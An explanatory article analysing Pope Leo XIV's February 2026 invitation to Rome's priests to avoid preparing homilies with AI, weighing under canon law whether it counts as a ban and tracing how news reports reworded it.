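# Media coverage of Pope Leo XIV's February 2026 remarks on AI-written homilies, and the claim that he banned them

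## What the pope said to Rome's priests on 19 February 2026

Pope Leo XIV, who took office in May 2025, leads the Catholic Church worldwide and is also the bishop of Rome. On 19 February 2026 he met Rome's priests at the Vatican and, during an answer about parish work, invited them to resist the temptation to prepare homilies with artificial intelligence (AI). A homily is the talk a priest or deacon gives at Mass to explain the readings; general news outlets often call it a sermon. News agencies, Catholic media, technology sites and translated reports carried the remark over the next two months, and some called it a ban.

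### The meeting

Leo has authority over the priests of the Diocese of Rome both as pope and as their bishop, as Rome Reports' *What is the urgent priority for today?* (2026) pointed out. He had received them in the same place, the Paul VI Hall, eight months earlier, and said then that he wished to get to know them personally (Leo XIV, *Audience with the clergy of the diocese of Rome*, 2025). He also called the diocese a very particular one because many of its priests come from other parts of the world, especially to study (Vatican, French text, 2025).

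The February meeting fell on the first Thursday of Lent, the penitential season before Easter. Exaudi's *Pope Leo XIV exhorts the clergy of Rome* (2026) reported that hundreds attended. Popes had taken questions from Rome's priests before. Leo's predecessor, Francis, held a similar conversation with about 200 of them in June 2024, according to the Holy See Press Office (2024).

The official transcript in the Press Office's bulletin covers both halves of the morning. In the first half, Leo XIV gave a public address on a phrase from St Paul about rekindling the gift of God (Leo XIV, 2026, *Audience with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome*). He asked parishes to put the proclamation of the Gospel ahead of the routine administration of sacraments, to plan with neighbouring parishes, and to stay close to young people. He ended by speaking to the younger priests about loneliness and exhaustion.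 The address briefly mentions the "virtual world" in which young people live, but it does not mention AI.

The second half took place off camera, Mancini (2026) reported in *Pope tells priests to use their brains, not AI, to write homilies* for the Catholic broadcaster EWTN. The Vatican released the text the next day, according to Catholic Connect's *Pope Leo XIV in Dialogue with Rome's Priests* (2026). Cardinal Baldo Reina, the cardinal vicar, who helps the pope run the diocese, introduced this half. He explained that many priests had wanted to ask something, so the organisers had grouped the questions into four, one for each age group.

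Francesco Melone, whom Leo had ordained the previous May, asked how young priests can bring the Gospel to young people without turning it into entertainment. Giacomo Pavanello, who runs a parish of about 40,000 people in the Magliana district, asked about pastoral work in a secular city. Romano De Angelis, a hospital chaplain with 39 years in the priesthood, asked about friendship and jealousy among priests. Tonino Panfili, a year older than the pope, spoke for the elderly and the sick.

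Leo's four answers run to several thousand words, mostly about loneliness, friendship, study and prayer, but screens come up in each. In the first answer he described young people who have a smartphone in their pocket and no human contact. In the third he wanted priests to meet regularly in person, though he allowed that meeting by screen has some value. In the fourth he complained of the priest who stays at home looking at the internet while lay people take Communion to the sick. His remark about AI, in the second answer, draws the same contrast between being present to people and letting a device come between.

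### Where the remark falls

Pavanello asked about inculturation, the Church's word for how the Gospel takes root in a particular culture. He wanted to know what a priest's priority should be in a postmodern city that marginalizes religion, and how to avoid falling back on past methods.

Leo XIV began by saying that he had lived in Rome in the 1980s, from 2000 to about 2013, and for the last three years, and that he had found a different city each time, though the streets and potholes were the same. He concluded that a priest has to know a community before he can serve it, and that a priest who moves to a new parish cannot assume that what worked in the old one will work again.

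Leo turned to AI and the internet only after that, calling them a reality that arrives "even if we do not want it" and that is already present in a priest's life. He then said the sentence that made the news: "Incidentally, I invite you to resist the temptation to prepare homilies with artificial intelligence!" The whole passage on AI is about 180 words long in English. He then moved on to prayer, which he offered as part of the answer to all the questions.

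*The Pope to Roman priests*, in the Sardinian newspaper L'Unione Sarda, reported that he made the remark "jokingly but not entirely". The transcript doesn't show whether he was joking, though the exclamation mark and his mention of potholes a few lines earlier suggest he was at ease. He immediately gave serious reasons for the remark.

### The two arguments

Leo's first argument is about the priest's mind. He said that muscles die if people do not use them, that the brain also needs use, and that priests must therefore exercise their intelligence "a little so as not to lose this ability". The argument assumes, though Leo did not say so, that preparing a homily is one of the regular occasions when a priest gets this exercise. If so, a priest who hands the work to software loses something even if the software writes well.

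He returned to the same worry in his third answer, which was not about AI. A priest had once told him that he had not opened a book since leaving the seminary. Leo thought this was sad for the man and for the faithful, who "have to listen to God knows what". His model was a group of priests in Chicago who had met every month since their ordination and took turns choosing an article for the others to read and discuss. So the muscle comparison is part of a broader plea for lifelong study, and it would apply equally to a priest who reads out somebody else's sermon from a book. It applies less to one who uses a chatbot to find a half-remembered quotation and then does the thinking himself.

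Leo then said, "But it takes much more than that." His next sentence is ungrammatical, as speech often is, but its meaning is clear enough: to give a true homily is to share the faith, and AI will never be able to do that. This means a machine cannot give a true homily, but it does not by itself rule out a priest giving one from notes that a machine helped him write, because the priest is still a believer.

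The next sentence, which Leo introduced as "the most important part", closes the gap. He told the priests that people in a parish "want to see your faith", and the priests' own experience of having known and loved Jesus Christ. On this view the congregation comes for testimony, which has to come from the person giving it, so a well-made explanation of the readings by someone or something else would not give them what they came for. The argument depends mostly on Leo's definition of a "true homily", and anyone who thinks of a homily mainly as instruction will find it less compelling, since good instruction can come from many sources.

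The passage also answers Pavanello's question more closely than its opening "incidentally" suggests. Leo spoke of offering a service that is, "let's say inculturated", in the parish where the priest works, picking up a word from the question. A homily from a general-purpose chatbot has the same weakness as a pastoral plan carried over from the last parish, because neither was written by someone who had met the parishioners. This connects the two halves of Leo's answer, though he did not spell out the connection.

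### Followers and likes

The remark about TikTok, the short-video platform, comes in the next paragraph of the transcript, after Leo XIV began speaking about prayer. He wanted priests to do more than hurry through the breviary, the book of daily prayers they must say, and mentioned that he carries it on his phone. He then said that a priest whose life is rooted in prayer can offer people something that is not his own.

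Leo then brought up TikTok, imitating someone who thinks he has "so many followers, so many likes" because people see what he is saying. He replied to this person, "It is not you". He said that if priests are not passing on the message of Jesus Christ, "perhaps we are mistaken", and they need to reflect with great humility on who they are and what they are doing.

In the TikTok passage, Leo warned priests against vanity, because a priest with a large audience may come to believe that the audience is there for him. He did not mention AI or ask anyone to close an account or stop posting. If anything, his warning against offering only themselves has the opposite emphasis from the homily passage, where he wanted priests to put more of themselves into their preaching. The two are compatible because he wanted priests to preach from their faith, which he regarded as something received. But he made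 the two points for different reasons, and only the homily passage contains a request about a tool.

### The Italian original

Leo spoke in Italian. The original text appears among the pope's addresses in the issue of *Acta Apostolicae Sedis* (2026), the Holy See's official gazette, dated 6 March. The Vatican's index page *Speeches 2026 February* (2026) lists the text in seven languages. The English version follows the Italian closely, with a few small differences.

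| Italian | Word for word | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| Tra parentesi | Between brackets | Incidentally |
| faccio l'invito a resistere | I make the invitation to resist | I invite you to resist |
| mai arriverà a poter condividere la fede | will never get as far as being able to share the faith | will never be able to share the faith |
| la tua fede | your faith (to one person) | your faith |
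| vogliamo essere noi | we want to be us | we want to be ourselves |

*Tra parentesi* is ordinary Italian for "by the way", so both versions present the request as an aside. The verb is as mild in Italian as in English. The Italian is, if anything, slightly less direct, because Leo "made the invitation" without saying to whom.

Leo used stronger language elsewhere that morning. In his prepared address, he told the younger priests *vi esorto*, "I urge you", when he asked them for daily faithfulness in their relationship with God. He used the milder *vi invito*, "I invite you", when he asked them never to close themselves off, and in his last answer he wanted to "invite" everyone present to think of a sick or elderly person they could visit. His request about AI is in this milder register, that of a bishop advising his clergy. The word "temptation" in that request is also mild. In the prepared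 address, Leo spoke of the "temptation" of parishes to be wrapped up in themselves, which is a bad habit of overworked institutions rather than a grave offence.

Leo used the plural *la vostra* for "your intelligence", addressing the whole room, then switched to the familiar singular *la tua* for "your faith", as if speaking to a single priest. The English "your" also obscures this change, which suits the argument from faith, the more personal of the two.

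In the TikTok passage, *vogliamo essere noi* makes better sense as a wish to be the ones who count, because it comes just before the boast about followers. The English translation, "We want to be ourselves", is a little misleading because it sounds like a wish for authenticity.

### What Leo had already said about AI

AI had been a theme of Leo's from the first days of his pontificate. Two days after his election he told the cardinals that he had taken his name mainly from Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* dealt with labour in the industrial revolution, and that the Church now faced another industrial revolution and the development of AI. Speaking to journalists the same month, in an address whose Italian text Opus Dei carries, he said AI had immense potential and asked for responsibility and discernment in its use. In November 2025 a Jesuit read out Leo's message to the Builders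 AI Forum in Rome, for which some 200 engineers, investors, media producers and bishops had registered. Leo asked them "to place technology at the service of evangelization", and his examples included algorithms for Catholic education and platforms that "tell the Christian story with truth and beauty". Catholic News Service's *Pope Leo XIV urges Catholic technologists to spread the Gospel with AI* (2025) noted that he had not before tied the promise of AI directly to the Church's missionary work. Given these examples, he cannot have thought AI unfit for religious subjects as such, so his definition of a homily is all the more important to the February remark.

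The nearest precedent is Leo's message for the Church's World Day of Communications, published on 24 January 2026, less than four weeks before the meeting. According to Catholic News Service's *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says* (2026), he wrote that the task was not to stop digital innovation "but to guide it", and accepted that AI can give "support and assistance in managing communication tasks". But he also warned of chatbots that pass for friends, fabricated images and voices, and the power of a handful of companies, and he called for clear labels on AI-made content. He wrote that people who avoid the effort of thinking for themselves, and settle for "an artificial statistical compilation", risk eroding their cognitive, emotional and communication skills in the long run. His comparison with an unused muscle on 19 February applied the same idea to priests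 preparing homilies.

### What the passage leaves open

Leo's January message distinguished, at least roughly, between getting help with a task and surrendering the thinking, but his remark to the priests did not. He spoke of "preparing" homilies (*preparare*), which can mean looking up what a Greek word means, finding a commentary, making an outline, or drafting, shortening or translating the text. Both of his arguments count heavily against having software compose the homily. The muscle argument also has some force against using it to search for background reading, but the argument from faith has very little.

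Translation is the hardest case, and it is a practical question in Rome because many of the diocese's priests come from abroad. A foreign priest may think through a homily in his own language, draw on his own faith, and then want AI to help him put it into Italian. Neither of Leo's reasons clearly applies to that use, and nothing in the transcript shows that he had such priests in mind.

Leo XIV also set no penalty or start date for the request and assigned no one to check compliance, all of which matters for whether his words could bind anybody. He did not ask priests who had already used AI to tell their congregations. He was speaking to the priests of his own diocese and did not extend the request to deacons, who also preach, or to clergy elsewhere.

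## Whether the remark could count as a ban

A ban is a binding rule that forbids an act, issued by someone with the authority to make it. The Catholic Church has its own legal system, canon law, with fairly exact requirements for making such rules, so anyone can check Leo's sentence against them. Canon law has two codes and operates at two levels, as Valdrini explains in *Roman Catholic Canon Law*. Universal law applies to the whole Church, and particular law applies to one part of it, usually a diocese. Rome's priests come under the Code of Canon Law, which governs the Latin Church, to which most Catholics belong.

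Leo had the authority to ban AI-written homilies, in Rome or in every parish in the world, without a vote of the bishops. Canon 331 of the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law* gives a pope "supreme, full, immediate, and universal ordinary power", which he can always exercise freely. ("Ordinary" means that the power comes with the office.) Under canon 333 this power reaches every diocese, and nobody can appeal against a papal decree.

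### Promulgation and the official gazette

Under canon 7, a law exists only once the legislator has promulgated it, or formally made it known as a law. Catholic Online distinguishes this from publication, which spreads knowledge of what the legislator has enacted. Under canon 8 of the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law*, the legislator normally promulgates a universal law in the *Acta Apostolicae Sedis*, the official gazette, and the law takes effect three months after the issue date. For a particular law, the legislator chooses the method, and the law takes effect after one month. Either kind of law can set a different interval, and some universal laws bind at once because of their subject.

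Under these rules, the remark would normally have taken force as a universal law in early June, because the gazette printed it in the issue of 6 March 2026. As a law for Rome alone, promulgated when Leo spoke it aloud, it would have taken force on 19 March. Leo set no shorter interval, so a February report that priests could no longer use AI would have been premature in either case.

According to Catholic Online, Church authorities below the pope have no prescribed form for promulgating laws, and reading a decree aloud at a local synod was enough. A bishop who announced a new rule to his assembled priests might therefore argue that he had promulgated it. But he would have to present it as a rule, and Leo introduced his sentence with "incidentally", which suggests he meant it as an aside.

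The gazette prints the whole of that morning, both the public address and the dialogue, over sixteen pages, with the remark about AI on page 320. Printing a papal remark there does not by itself promulgate it as law. The editors filed the text under *Allocutiones*, or addresses, a heading that also covers very informal material. A few pages later, Leo jokes with a community of Salesians, a religious order he had visited as a boy before he joined the Augustinians. He tells them that they came second, and the editors note the laughter in square brackets. The dialogue with Rome's priests also includes his suggestion that the parish priest with the best cook should invite the others to lunch, which created no legal duty.

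A document at the front of the same issue shows how Leo writes when he intends to change the law. In this chirograph, a type of papal document, dated 12 February 2026, he abolished the committee that organised the Church's World Children's Day. He begins the operative part with *dispongo quanto segue*, "I order the following". Five numbered paragraphs then suppress the committee, repeal its statute, end its members' appointments, transfer its work to another office, and settle its accounts. Leo closes by giving the text immediate force, notwithstanding anything to the contrary, and ordering its promulgation in the Vatican newspaper, *L'Osservatore Romano*. He signed it a week before he met the priests, and the passage about homilies contains no similar language.

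Publication in the gazette is therefore weak evidence either way. If the editors had left the dialogue out, that would have counted against a universal law, but it would not have settled whether the remark was a diocesan rule or an order to particular people, since neither has to appear there. The heading and wording are much better evidence than the fact that the dialogue was printed.

### An order to the priests in the hall

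A Church authority can also give an order without making a law. Canon 49 of the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law* calls this a singular precept, a decree that directly "enjoins" a specific person or group to do something or to refrain from it. Of all the forms in the Code, this is the closest to Leo's remark on 19 February, because he was speaking to identifiable people under his authority and wanted them to refrain from something.

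The formal requirements weaken the case for calling the remark a ban, but they do not rule it out. Under canons 37 and 51, an authority should put such a decree in writing, and under canon 54 nobody can enforce it without a proper document. Under canon 55, if a very grave reason prevents handing over the text, someone may read it to the person concerned before a notary or two witnesses, and everyone present then signs a record. The transcript shows no such procedure. But canon 58 provides that a precept given without a proper document lapses when the authority of the person who gave it ends, which implies that such precepts can exist. A determined defender of the word "ban" could therefore argue that Leo gave an oral precept that binds for as long as he is pope, even though nobody could enforce it.

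This theory is hard to sustain because enjoining people to do something leaves them no choice, and Leo only invited the priests. Even if the theory were right, the ban would be narrower than most readers would understand by "the pope bans AI homilies". Under canon 52, a decree binds only the people for whom the authority gave it, and under canon 36 nobody may extend it to other cases. Leo would have bound, at most, some hundreds of priests in one city.

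Even if the sentence is ambiguous, the Code's rules of interpretation make it unlikely to bind priests. Under canon 17, readers interpret a law by the proper meaning of its words in their text and context, and consider such things as the law's purpose and the mind of the legislator only if doubt remains. Under canon 14, a law does not oblige anyone while there is a doubt about the law itself, so a priest who honestly could not tell whether Leo had laid down a rule would not have to act as if he had.

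### The existing rules on preaching

Canon 767 of the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law* already prohibits anyone but a priest or deacon from giving the homily, in which he is to explain the mysteries of faith and the norms of Christian life from the sacred text. Adoremus quotes a norm for the United States that allows lay people to preach on some occasions, but never at the point in the Mass reserved for the homily, and that bars bishops from granting exceptions.

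Canon 767 regulates who preaches the homily and on what subject, but leaves the preparation to the preacher. An AI-written homily therefore doesn't break the canon just because a chatbot is neither a priest nor a deacon. A priest who reads out a chatbot's text is still the person giving the homily, as he would be if he read a sermon by St Augustine, though he may be preaching badly and, by Leo's definition, may not be giving a "true homily". Canon 18 also calls for a strict reading of any law that restricts the free exercise of rights, which makes it harder to apply canon 767 to software.

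A rule on AI would most naturally fall under canon 772, which requires everyone who preaches to follow the norms of the diocesan bishop. In Rome that bishop is Leo, so he could have issued a norm on how to prepare homilies. Dioceses do publish rules of this kind. The Diocese of Oakland's *Lay Preaching* (2024), from California, quotes the relevant canons and then gives numbered norms. The first allows only a priest or deacon with faculties, meaning the bishop's permission to preach, to give the homily after the Gospel at Mass. That norm is specific enough for a priest to check whether he is complying, but if Leo's remark were a ban, a priest in Rome would first have to decide for himself what "preparing" a homily covered.

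### The case for the stronger word

In everyday speech, a ban doesn't require a formal decree. People say, for example, that a parent has banned phones at dinner. Headlines follow everyday usage, so it is reasonable to argue that Leo banned AI homilies in this looser sense.

Leo's authority over his audience bears on whether the remark could count as a ban. Under canon 273 of the *Code of Canon Law*, clerics have a special obligation of reverence and obedience to the pope and to their own ordinary, the Church official who governs them, normally the diocesan bishop. For most priests these are two different men, but for a priest of the Diocese of Rome, Leo is both. Under canon 274, a priest must also take on any job his ordinary gives him, unless he has a legitimate excuse. A priest whose next parish depends on his bishop therefore has a practical reason to pay attention to what the bishop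 dislikes, even when the bishop says it gently.

Church authorities also tend to phrase firm expectations as requests. In the gazette's previous issue, dated 6 February 2026, a decree for the eighth centenary of St Francis's death "firmly asks" (*con fermezza chiede*) priests to make themselves available to hear confessions. The decree was issued by the Apostolic Penitentiary, the Vatican tribunal that deals with indulgences, and is valid for a year despite any contrary provision. If Roman officials can put a request inside a legal act, the argument goes, then "I invite you" may be a polite way of telling priests what to do.

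Publicity adds to the pressure in a way that a private word from a bishop would not. The Vatican released the text, and the news reached parishioners as well as priests. A Roman priest whose homily sounds AI-written may now face parishioners who have read what the pope thinks of that.

Some priests may therefore plausibly have felt they had to comply, and reporters would be fully justified in writing that Leo "urged" them to avoid AI. But pressure differs from prohibition, first in whom it affects. A law covers everyone in the class it names, including those who never heard of it, because under canon 15 the Church does not presume that people are ignorant of the law. A papal wish puts the most pressure on a priest who was in the hall, less on one in another country, and none on one who missed the news.

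The remark also differs from a ban in how it could be enforced. If the cardinal vicar found out that a parish priest had taken his Sunday homily from a chatbot, he could tell the priest that the pope would be disappointed, but he could not cite a rule the priest had broken. The obligation of obedience in canon 273 would not change this, because obedience is a response to a command. Canon 273 also mentions reverence, which seems to better describe what a priest owes to his bishop's invitation. He should take it seriously and have a good reason if he declines.

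A ban and an invitation differ perhaps most clearly in how they treat exceptions. Someone who wants to be free of a Church law in a particular case needs a dispensation, a formal relaxation of the law. Under canon 89, priests cannot grant one without express power, and canon 90 requires a just and reasonable cause. If Leo had banned AI, a foreign priest in Rome who wanted it only for translation would have to apply for permission. Since Leo made an invitation instead, that priest can decide for himself.

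Everyday usage also counts against calling the remark a ban. A parent who bans phones at dinner expects to see none and will step in if one appears. If the parent instead said, "I invite you to resist the temptation to look at your phones", the children would understand what was wanted but would not say that phones were banned. The Penitentiary's decree does not support calling the remark a ban either, because the decree's legal force comes from the document in which the verb appears, and Leo's remark was not part of such a document.

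### A real prohibition on AI

The Vatican does forbid some uses of AI. The Pontifical Commission for Vatican City State, which legislates for the city state, issued guidelines on AI by decree in December 2024, and they took effect on 1 January 2025. The guidelines prohibit, among other things, AI systems that discriminate against people, harm them through subliminal manipulation, exclude people with disabilities, or violate human dignity. A five-member commission monitors how the city state uses AI.

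Unlike Leo's remark, these rules were issued by a legislator acting in that role, and they have an effective date, a list of forbidden acts and a body to monitor compliance. But they apply only to Vatican City State, which the pope governs as head of state, and to its administration. The Diocese of Rome is a separate institution, and its parishes, including Pavanello's in the Magliana, are in Italy. The Vatican's index to the 2024 volume of the gazette also lists city-state law under its own heading, apart from the pope's homilies, letters and other acts.

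The guidelines do not regulate preaching, though a priest who works in a Vatican office may have to follow them in that job. They show that Vatican authorities were willing to forbid particular uses of AI more than a year before Leo met Rome's priests. Axios later presented the guidelines alongside his remark, but they do not make it a rule.

### Five strengths of wording

"Ban" is the strongest of many verbs a reporter could choose. The verbs fall roughly into five levels, according to how much freedom they leave the listener.

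| Step | Example verb | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advises or asks | invites | "firmly asks", where the adverb adds pressure |
| 2. Urges or warns | exhorts | "warns", when a penalty is to follow |
| 3. Tells not to | tells | "tells priests to use their brains, not AI" |
| 4. Instructs or demands | orders | "instructs", when it means "teaches" |
| 5. Bans or forbids | prohibits | "reserves", when it shuts everyone else out |

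Leo's own wording belongs on the first step. The Penitentiary's phrase, "firmly asks", fits the second better because "firmly" makes the request about as strong as "urges". A warning usually belongs on the second step too, since people can warn others without having the power to punish them. But in canon law a warning can be a formal stage before a sanction. Under canon 84, if the holder of a privilege gravely abuses it and a warning has no effect, the authority that granted the privilege is to take it away. A headline saying the pope "warns priests" could have either sense, and readers would need the rest of the story to tell which the reporter meant.

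EWTN's headline is on the third step. It puts the request positively and mentions AI only by contrast, but a priest who followed it would still have to stop using AI to write his homilies. "Instructs" is ambiguous because bishops regularly instruct people in the faith, so "the pope instructed priests about AI" might describe a lesson. With an infinitive, as in "instructed priests to avoid AI", it means an order. The last case is Canon 767, which reserves the homily to priests and deacons. It doesn't use any word for forbidding, but it has the same effect as a ban for a lay person who wants to give a homily.

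The headline and body of a single report can fall on different steps, so it makes sense to grade them separately. A headline writer may choose "bans" for a story that quotes the invitation accurately.

The third step is the hardest to interpret, because "tells priests not to" could describe either advice or an order. English uses the same construction to report almost any sentence that begins with "don't". A doctor tells a patient not to worry, a friend tells someone not to buy a particular car, and a police officer tells a driver not to move, but only the officer is giving an order.

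In his prepared address that same morning, Leo told the younger priests, "do not be afraid to share your experiences". A reporter could accurately write that the pope told priests not to be afraid, and readers would understand this as encouragement. "Pope tells priests not to use AI for homilies" has the same structure, but it sounds more like an order because a superior can forbid the use of AI. It is also a little stronger than what he said, since he did not say "do not" in the remark about AI. A reporter could defend "tells" as ordinary shorthand for advice, but readers have to judge its force from what they know about the speaker, and most know that priests answer to the pope.

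## How the remark left a closed meeting

Few of the reporters who used these verbs had heard Leo speak. He took the questions off camera, so the remark about homilies first became public through priests who had been in the hall. By 23 February, the fifth day of the story, several versions of the same sentence were circulating, and much of the wording that later outlets used had already appeared.

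### Thursday and Friday

On Thursday 19 February the Vatican publicised only the pope's address that morning, not the dialogue that followed. The Holy See Press Office's Italian bulletin for that day, *Incontro con il Clero della Diocesi di Roma* (2026), opens with a notice that introduces the address and does not mention a dialogue. Similarly, the first-day report on Vatican News, the Holy See's news service, led with the call to rekindle the faith and to be close to families and young people (Lubov, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV meets with Priests of the Diocese of Rome*).

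L'Unione Sarda reported Leo's remark about AI on Friday 20 February and attributed it to people present at the meeting. Its short article quotes the key sentence three times, with different wording each time: "Don't use artificial intelligence to prepare homilies" in the headline, "Don't prepare homilies using artificial intelligence" in the first line, and "Resist and don't use artificial intelligence for homilies" further down. None of the three matches the transcript, though the last keeps his verb "resist".

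The rest of the newspaper's quotation is much closer to the official English. In it, Leo says that people want to see "your experience of having loved Jesus Christ and his Gospel", which omits only the words "known and". Whoever supplied this had a very good memory, or notes, or perhaps a recording. One phrase is stronger in the newspaper's version, which says that an unused brain "dies", whereas Leo said that only of muscles. A reader who noticed the newspaper's comment that he spoke "jokingly but not entirely" would probably take the three commands less literally.

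L'Unione Sarda credited its photograph of the pope to ANSA, Italy's main news agency. The credit covers only the picture, so it isn't evidence that ANSA also supplied the quotation.

Mancini's EWTN News story relied on a single unnamed priest. The priest had spoken to ACI Stampa, EWTN's Italian-language sister service, which published the story first. EWTN then translated and adapted it. The priest went through all four of Leo's answers in order, and his account is a good summary but a less reliable record of what anyone said. Leo's remark that it is very important to know a community if you want to love and serve it became "To love your community, you must know it". Romano De Angelis, who asked the third question, told three stories about friendship among priests and listed three dangers to it. The account reduced this to a complaint that priests cannot rejoice in a colleague's success.

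On AI, the priest said that Leo "invited us to use our brains more and not artificial intelligence" to prepare homilies, "as he now sees and hears happening". "Invited" is accurate. But in the transcript, Leo spoke only of a temptation, and of AI and the internet as present in a priest's life. He did not say he had seen or heard of priests using AI to prepare homilies. The priest may have inferred this, which would be reasonable, since people usually warn against a temptation because they think someone feels it. The priest used the words "strong recommendation" only for what Leo said next, about prayer.

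Neither Mancini nor L'Unione Sarda cited a Vatican text, and both probably gathered their material before one was available. Both reports are dated 20 February, so it is unclear which came first, but ACI Stampa's Italian story must have preceded EWTN's English one.

### When the Vatican released the text

The transcript came out that same Friday. Cernuzio (2026) wrote in *Pope in dialogue with Rome's priests*, a Vatican News report, that the session took place on Thursday and that its contents "were released the next day, on Friday, February 20". Catholic Connect gave the same date, but this adds little because it was summarising Vatican News. Cernuzio is still a good source for the date, since he was writing for the Holy See's own news service and quoted Leo's answers at such length that he must have had a text or a recording.

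Leo XIV's address and the dialogue now share one page of the English bulletin, under the heading 19.02.2026. That is the date of the audience, but a reader could easily take it for the date on which the Vatican published both.

Some later outlets made the one-day gap sound more dramatic than it was. GMX's *Pope Leo XIV implores Catholic priests not to use AI*, a March story on the email provider's news page, reported that the details "were unsealed the following day". Nigerian Bulletin also described the remarks as "subsequently unsealed". In *Pope says priests should stop using AI to write sermons* (Samoa Observer, 2 March), Vaa (2026) wrote more neutrally that the details "surfaced the next day".

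GMX had the right day, but "unsealed" suggests that someone had placed the exchange under secrecy and then lifted it. Cernuzio described only a closed-door session and a release the next day. The priest who spoke to ACI Stampa did so anonymously, perhaps out of caution, but that is weak evidence of a secrecy rule. Transcribing and checking several thousand spoken words could also plausibly take a day.

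### Four versions of one sentence

Cernuzio treated the remark as secondary. His headline was about friendship, envy and the internet, and his first paragraph mentioned homilies among the pope's "specific recommendations". The subheading further down, "No to homilies prepared with Artificial Intelligence", is blunter than the text beneath it, where Cernuzio wrote that Leo "warned against" the temptation. He used the verb "invited" for a different point, that the priests should enter into real life.

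OSV News, a Catholic news agency in the United States, moved AI to the top of the story. Mares's *Pope Leo XIV tells priests not to use AI to write homilies* drew on Cernuzio's report, cited Vatican News in the text and named Cernuzio at the end as a contributor. Her headline and opening sentence changed the meaning in two ways. They replaced "prepare" with "write", as Mancini's headline had, although "write" is narrower because preparing also includes background reading. They also applied "tells priests not to" to both using AI and pursuing "likes" on TikTok, although Leo had made no request about TikTok.

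The table sets the request in each report beside the official transcript.

| Version | How it gives the request | Dropped | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo XIV, official English | "Incidentally, I invite you to resist the temptation to prepare homilies with artificial intelligence!" | | |
| L'Unione Sarda | "Resist and don't use artificial intelligence for homilies" | "Incidentally", "I invite you", "the temptation" | "don't use" |
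| Mancini, quoting a priest | "invited us to use our brains more and not artificial intelligence" | "Incidentally", "resist the temptation" | "use our brains more" |
| Cernuzio | warned against "the temptation to prepare homilies with Artificial Intelligence" | "Incidentally", "I invite you to resist" | "warned against" |
| Mares | priests should resist "the temptation to prepare homilies with artificial intelligence" | "Incidentally", "I invite you" | "should" |

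All four reports omit "incidentally". Only the priest's summary, otherwise the loosest of the four, describes the request with Leo's verb, "invite". The two reports that relied on people in the hall kept some sign of how lightly Leo spoke, one through its verb and the other through its comment on his tone. Cernuzio and Mares quoted him more exactly but started the quotation after the invitation. "Warned" and "urged" (the verb in Mares's first sentence) are both fair descriptions and only one step above "invites" on the wording scale. But readers who saw neither "incidentally" nor "I invite you" missed the two best clues that this was advice.

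Cernuzio's version had the most influence on later coverage because so many outlets copied it. A small difference in translation makes the copying easy to trace. In the official English, priests should exercise their intelligence so as not to lose "this ability", while Cernuzio's report has "this capacity". Mares, GMX and *Pope Implores Priests to Stop Writing Sermons Using ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026), on the technology site Futurism, also have "capacity". So all three were quoting Vatican News, directly or at second hand, rather than the Press Office's English transcript.

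The copying also spread Cernuzio's cuts. He left out "But it takes much more than that" and "the most important part", the phrases with which Leo had ranked faith above mental exercise. He linked the two arguments with "moreover" instead, so someone who read only his version, or a story based on it, could not tell which argument Leo thought mattered more. Cernuzio also turned Leo's broken sentence about sharing the faith into "to give a true homily is to share faith", which is easier to quote and doesn't change the meaning.

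Diocesan and other Catholic outlets quickly republished Mares's story. The earliest dated copy is The Good Newsroom's *Pope Leo XIV Tells Priests Not to Use AI to Write Homilies* (2026), from 22 February. The Catholic Review ran Mares's text the next day, and the National Catholic Reporter published a shortened version, which Axios later used. Mares's first sentence contained a typo, "urged priests to not to use". The Good Newsroom corrected it, while the Catholic Review and the National Catholic Reporter kept it.

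On 23 February, the Catholic magazine Omnes published Mares's *Pope urges not to use AI for homilies* (2026). In its opening sentence, Leo asks priests not to use AI "to write his homilies", and a later sentence uses the Spanish abbreviation for artificial intelligence, "IA". The Spanish *sus* can mean "his" or "their", so at least part of the text had probably been translated into Spanish and back. A careless reader could have concluded that the pope was worried about who wrote his own homilies. But "urges" in the headline was closer to what he said than "tells" in the OSV News headline.

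### "Use our brains more"

The best-known phrase in the coverage came from the unnamed priest, whose account ACI Stampa was the first to publish. Leo spoke in Italian, the priest summarised his remarks for an Italian service, and EWTN's English wording is a translation of that summary. The closest words in the transcript are "the brain needs to be used", and Leo then explains that intelligence has to be exercised "a little".

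The phrase is a fair summary, but its tone differs from Leo's. In English, people say "use your brain" to someone who has just done something stupid, and "more" implies that the priests had been using theirs too little. Leo was talking about keeping up an ability, and he included himself by saying "our intelligence" before "your intelligence". The priest's version was not insulting either, since he was talking about himself and his colleagues. He told ACI Stampa that he was happy with the meeting and that priests had greatly appreciated a "very, very concrete speech".

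Mancini put the sentence in quotation marks and attributed it to the priest. His headline, "Pope tells priests to use their brains, not AI, to write homilies", left out that attribution, as headlines usually do. The Irish news site The Journal soon ran a nearly identical headline, *Pope asks priests to use their brains not AI to prepare homilies*. Its article refers to the meeting as "last Thursday" and carries a photograph from 22 February, so it appeared within a week of the meeting. It cited Vatican News as reporting that the pope encouraged priests to use their brain. Cernuzio's report does not contain that phrase, but it does contain "The brain needs to be used", which a writer could easily have turned into The Journal's wording without seeing EWTN's headline.

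The Voice News Weekly's *Pope Leo XIV urges priests* followed EWTN's account more clearly, including the phrase "off-camera exchange". Its headline continues after a colon with "Use your minds, not AI, for homilies". The colon makes the words look like Leo's own, and the headline changes the priest's "our brains" to "your minds".

PC Gamer's *Pope Leo's on the warpath about AI again* contains both the correct attribution and the mistake. The article was online by 26 February, when NewMaxx (2026) shared it in a link post with the same title. The headline quotes "The Pope invited us to use our brains more", which is what the priest said, and the article credits him and EWTN News. A few lines later, the writer calls "use your brains more" a good line "as AI dunks go". Changing "our" to "your" turned the priest's report of advice he had received into something the pope had apparently said to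 him. PC Gamer also adopted the priest's claim about what Leo "sees and hears happening", writing that the pope had bemoaned a trend of priests using AI for their homilies.

The priest who said "he invited us to use our brains" was condensing several sentences, so changing the pronoun to get "use your brains" doesn't recover the original words. The change is natural, though, for anyone who thinks he was reporting a single sentence.

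In the Samoa Observer, Vaa left the priest out and wrote that the pope had urged "his fellow ministers to use their brains more". Vaa used no quotation marks, so the sentence can still be read as a loose paraphrase of the transcript. GMX made the phrase a direct quotation when its second sentence said the pontiff urged his fellow clergymen to "use your brains more". The next sentence credits Vatican News with reporting the details of the meeting, so the quotation appears to come from that report, which does not contain it. The mismatched "your" shows that a paraphrase was turned into a quotation, since the sentence would normally need "their".

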